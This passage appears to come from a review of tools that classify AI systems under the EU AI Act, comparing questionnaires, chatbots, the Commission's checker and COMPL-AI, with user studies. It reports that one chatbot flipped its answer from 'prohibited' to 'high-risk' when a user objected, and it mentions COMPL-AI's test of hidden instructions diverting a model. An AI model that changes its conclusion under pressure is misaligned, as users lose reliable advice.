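| Test case | User's role | Expected outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion recognition at work | Deployer | Prohibited |
| CV screening | Provider | High-risk |
| Online shop's chatbot | Deployer | Transparency duties |
| General-purpose model that other firms can build on | Provider | General-purpose model duties |
| Email spam filter | Deployer | Minimal risk |
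| Model for research only | Provider | Out of scope |

Eight of the twelve tools are questionnaires. Tao and colleagues completed each one for all six cases, which gave them 48 reports. The other four tools don't produce comparable reports, so the researchers looked only at their features and the articles they cover.

Tao and colleagues recorded which articles each tool covers and how it words its results. They did not establish whether the tools' answers were legally correct, because that can depend on detailed facts and exceptions. A tool could therefore do well on every measure and still give the wrong answer.

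The results are also fairly old, since the researchers inspected the tools in September 2025, ten months before the Digital Omnibus on AI. They must have tested the Commission's checker later, because it launched on 8 October. Their findings on the Institute's checker are probably less outdated than most, since its changelog listed no later changes.

### Four kinds of tool

Tao and colleagues sort the twelve tools by how they work:

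| Kind | Number | What it does well | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branching questionnaire | 6, including the checker | Follows the "if this, then that" structure of the Act | Can leave users unsure why an answer led to a result |
| Fixed questionnaire | 2 | Quick to complete | Has the same questions for every system, so the advice is often generic |
| Chatbot | 2 | Easy to use, and can discuss most of the Act | Answers can vary with the wording or the underlying model |
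| Technical analysis tool | 2 | Examines evidence, such as a model's outputs or documentation | Needs technical skill, and does not determine the risk category |

A plain form's advantage is clearest in comparison with chatbots. The checker has fixed rules, so the same answers should always produce the same list. Tao and colleagues gave the same prompt twice to EU AI Act Insight, a chatbot that runs on OpenAI's models. With GPT-4o it wrongly classified a system as prohibited, and with the newer GPT-5 it correctly classified the system as high-risk. In another conversation it switched from "prohibited" to "high-risk" as soon as the user objected. The second answer was better, but a user could presumably push it towards a worse one in the same way.

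But both chatbots cover Articles 9 to 15, the detailed requirements for high-risk systems, and none of the six branching questionnaires does. One of the fixed questionnaires covers Articles 9 to 14, and its reports average more than 1,000 words.

### How the checker did

Tao and colleagues rate the checker, the Commission's checker and the AI Act Risk Navigator as the three strongest tools overall. The Navigator comes from TÜV AI.Lab, a joint venture of German testing and certification companies. TÜV SÜD, one of the lab's owners, describes the Navigator as a free multiple-choice tool for people without much legal expertise and says it does not replace a legal evaluation.

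All three tools identify a risk category, cite the relevant articles, help users with the questions, explain what happens to their data and let them keep the result. The researchers also credit the Institute's checker with showing its logic. The differences are in the details:

| | The checker | The Commission's checker | TÜV's Risk Navigator |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Contents of the report** | | | |
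| User's role | No | Yes | Yes |
| What the law regulates, such as a model or a system | No | Yes | Yes |
| Legal justification | No | No | Yes |
| Instructions | Yes | No | Yes |
| **Articles covered** | | | |
| AI literacy (4) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Requirements for high-risk systems (9 to 15) | No | No | No |
| Provider duties (16) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Deployer duties (26) | Yes | No | No |
| Fundamental rights impact assessment (27) | Yes | No | No |
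| Registration (49) | Yes | Yes | No |
| **Wording** | | | |
| Average share of sentences with a hedge | 58.7% | 82.8% | 33.9% |

The checker is the only one of the eight questionnaires that covers Article 27. It gets full credit for this even though its question on impact assessments omits banks and insurers. A "No" can also be misleading, because none of the six test cases involves a deployer of a high-risk system, and the researchers may have missed duties that the Commission's checker shows only to those deployers. TÜV promises users of its tool a risk category, so the tool can hardly be faulted for not listing every duty.

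The gaps in the checker's reports matter most when the reader isn't the person who answered the questions. A report might list Article 16 without recording that the company is a provider or why its system is high-risk. A colleague or lawyer would need the original answers to check the result, so it makes sense to save those too.

Tao and colleagues measured hedging as the share of sentences in each report that contained at least one of 213 words and phrases expressing doubt or conditions, such as "may". The average for the eight questionnaires was 65.0%, so the checker's reports contain slightly less hedging than most.

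This measure is crude because it treats a hedge that the law requires the same as one that a further question could have resolved. Tao and colleagues would prefer reports that give the current conclusion, name the missing fact and explain how it would change the answer. The percentages are also erratic for short reports, because a single "may" in a three-sentence report changes the score by 33 points. The checker scored 33.3% for the prohibited system and 100% for the spam filter. In the CV-screening case, the Commission's checker hedged less than the Institute's (41.7% against 50.0%).

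Firmly worded results can also be wrong. TÜV's tool has the lowest hedging rate of the eight, but the researchers found that ticking "real-time biometric identification" led to the result "prohibited". The Act's ban covers only the use of such systems by law enforcement in public places. A casino that compares visitors' faces with a list of banned gamblers would not break that rule, although its system could well be high-risk and data protection law might still forbid it. To avoid the "prohibited" result, the casino would have to tick "none of the practices mentioned", which is also inaccurate.

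The second measure assesses whether users can act on a report. It is the percentage of sentences containing a directive word, such as "must", that do not give an instruction, so 0% is the best possible score. The checker scored 95.8%, the average was 84.0%, and the Commission's checker and TÜV's tool both scored 100%.

This poor result depends heavily on what counts as an instruction. "You need to follow these transparency obligations" does not count, because it names a duty without describing a procedure. When the researchers counted statements of duties too, the average fell to 32.6%. The measure also misses instructions that contain none of the directive words, which is presumably why TÜV's reports got the worst possible score even though they include instructions.

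For the emotion recognition system, the checker's report contained no directive words, so an employer would learn that the system may be illegal but not that they should stop using it. The AI Act Conformity Check, another non-profit's questionnaire, gave the same employer an instruction to "reconsider your usage" by changing or limiting what the system does.

### The Commission's checker

The European Commission's checker is the obvious alternative, because the Commission helps enforce the Act. The checker is part of an information platform that the Act requires the Commission's AI Office to run, as the law firm Reed Smith notes in *Get your AI Act together*. In August 2026, ten months after the launch, the Commission still described the checker as a beta version and offered it only in English.

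Like the Institute's results, those from the European Commission's checker are not binding. The Commission warns that the information on the site is "not necessarily comprehensive, complete, accurate or up to date" and accepts no liability for it. The Czech Telecommunication Office recommends the tool on its *Calculator* page, but says that the output is not an official position of the Commission and that users should consult a lawyer before relying on it.

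Lawyers at ZwillGen tested the tool soon after its launch and described the results in *The EU's AI Act Compliance Checker & Explorer* (2025). They found it useful for people who already understand their system well, because it leads to a clear outcome, summarises the main points and links to the right articles. But users have to know their role, and whether they have a general-purpose AI model or a system built on one. In ZwillGen's experience, clients need the most help with those questions.

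A company that adapts another firm's language model and sells a customer service chatbot built on it is probably the provider of the chatbot. It is harder to tell whether the company has also become the provider of a model, in which case a separate set of duties applies. Both the Commission's checker and the Institute's leave that judgement to the company.

Reed Smith was more positive about the help available, because users can open official guidance from within the question about general-purpose models. They still need to know whether training their model took more than 10^23 operations, a hundredth of the threshold for systemic risk. A company that bought its model from someone else may not know this.

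ZwillGen also had trouble with the definition of an AI system. Users who aren't sure whether the Act covers their product see five boxes with parts of the legal definition, and they apparently have to tick all five to stay within the law's scope. One part is autonomy, and the tool gives little indication of how much is enough. Depending on how cautious it is, a company might tick that box and take on duties it doesn't have, or leave it blank and conclude that the Act doesn't apply. The Institute's checker avoids this problem only because it has no such question.

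Some of the Commission's pop-up notes give useful examples, such as which ways of collecting voice samples or images the Act allows, but most only repeat the official text. ZwillGen advises treating the tool as "a starting review, not a decision engine" and writing down the reasons for any uncertain answer.

For now, a company can reasonably use both forms, since they are free. If the two lists differ, the company would know which question to take to a lawyer. Matching lists would be weaker evidence that the result is right, because the same person filling in both forms would probably make the same mistake twice.

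### COMPL-AI, which tests the model itself

Unlike the Compliance Checker, COMPL-AI runs tests on a large language model and scores the model's behaviour, so it doesn't rely on what a company says about its product.

COMPL-AI's developers started from six ethical principles in the Act, such as transparency and technical robustness (Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues, 2024, *COMPL-AI Framework*). They translated these into technical requirements and chose benchmarks, or standard tests, for those they could measure. For resistance to cyberattacks, for example, the current version tests whether instructions hidden in a text can divert a model from its task.

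The developers tried it on twelve well-known language models. Smaller models generally did poorly on robustness and safety, and almost all twelve had difficulty with diversity, non-discrimination and fairness. Many of the privacy tests were too simple to support a conclusion, and the developers found no suitable way to measure some requirements, including explainability.

COMPL-AI does not determine which legal category a system belongs to, which is the checker's main purpose. Guldimann and colleagues treat that as a separate problem and label each requirement with the categories it applies to. The CV-screening startup from the earlier example could use COMPL-AI to test the language model behind its product for bias, but not to find out whether the product is high-risk or whether its ranking of applicants is fair once the startup has added its own data and code.

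A good COMPL-AI score does not prove compliance either, and the tool's developers, ETH Zurich, INSAIT and LatticeFlow AI, say that it is not official auditing software. They have also been rebuilding the tests, and they say on the *COMPL-AI* page that scores from the old and new versions are not comparable, even for the same benchmark.

### Can users answer the questions?

Tao and colleagues found that none of the twelve tools checked whether a user's answers were complete and consistent before giving a result. Someone who misunderstands a term such as "biometric identification" will get the wrong list, with no warning from the form.

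The best evidence on how often users struggle comes from *Self-Service or Not?* (2025), by three Siemens researchers, Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner. They built their own branching questionnaire for classifying AI systems, had two legal experts check its logic, and tested it with 78 employees of a company with more than 100,000 staff.

In the first round, 11 people classified AI systems from their own work while researchers watched their screens. In the second, 67 people used a revised version of the tool by themselves. The software recorded how long they spent on each question and which help they opened, and they completed a survey afterwards.

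Only half of the first-round participants who answered the follow-up question felt confident using the tool by themselves, but at most ten people answered, so that figure is very rough. In the second round, 21 of the 67 participants had difficulty with particular questions. Nine of them named the question of whether EU product law covers the system and requires an outside conformity assessment. HR2 and HR3 in the checker cover the same issue.

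The first round shows why people go wrong:

- **Unclear terms.** Participants struggled with "AI system", "safety component" and "direct interaction" with people. The Act and the EU's machinery law define "safety component" differently, so an engineer who knows one definition can easily misapply the other.
- **Misuse instead of purpose.** In the question on prohibited practices, several people thought about how someone could abuse their system, not what it was for, and often misclassified it as a result.
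- **Unfinished products.** Systems with many functions, or still in development, were harder to classify because their purpose wasn't settled.

Schnitzer and colleagues also found that people who were unsure sometimes simply chose an answer and carried on.

Definitions and examples of classified systems were the most popular forms of help. Links to the law, which led to the Future of Life Institute's AI Act Explorer, were the least useful. Only six of the 67 people opened an expert's contact details, yet this option got the highest rating in the survey. Opinions on it were divided, probably because an expert matters much more to someone who is stuck than to anyone else.

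The checker's citations are excellent for a lawyer who wants to verify a question, but Tao and colleagues found no examples of AI systems in it. A few short examples next to HR3 and HR5 would probably help small companies more than further references to the Act. The Institute could take some from the Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems, which include examples from various sectors, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High Risk* (2026).

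The study measured confidence and difficulty, but it doesn't report how many people reached the right classification. The participants all worked for one company and used a tool with more built-in help than the checker has. They may also have known more about product safety rules than the founder of a software startup, so the checker's typical users could find the questions even harder.

Specialists have also had trouble classifying AI systems. An appliedAI review from March 2023, based on drafts of the Act, left 40% of systems unclassified. Depending on how those systems were classified, the high-risk share could have been anywhere from 18% to 58%. The review did not account for the exemption now in Article 6(3), and some system descriptions lacked the detail needed for a decision, according to the appliedAI Institute's *Risk Classification Database* page.

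The figure is therefore mainly of historical interest. *Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, a newer study by the appliedAI Institute, could not conclusively classify 69 of 628 German AI startups (11%). The final text of the law probably made classification easier, but the two samples are too different to show by how much. The first consisted mostly of industrial systems, while the second covered the riskiest use of each startup's AI. The institute also used language models for part of the newer study, and people checked the results.

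Better questions would not stop users from giving false answers on purpose. Tao and colleagues warn that people can leave out facts or repeat an assessment until they like the result. The checker's published flowchart makes this easier, because it shows that answering "No" at HR5 removes most of the duties.

Tao and colleagues recommend consistency checks and warnings when a user hasn't given enough information. The checker could add these at HR5 first. If a user ticks employment at HR4 and then denies any significant risk, the form could display the question "Does the system score, rank or compare individual people?" A "Yes" would not be conclusive, but it would be a good reason to show the definition of profiling again before the user continues.
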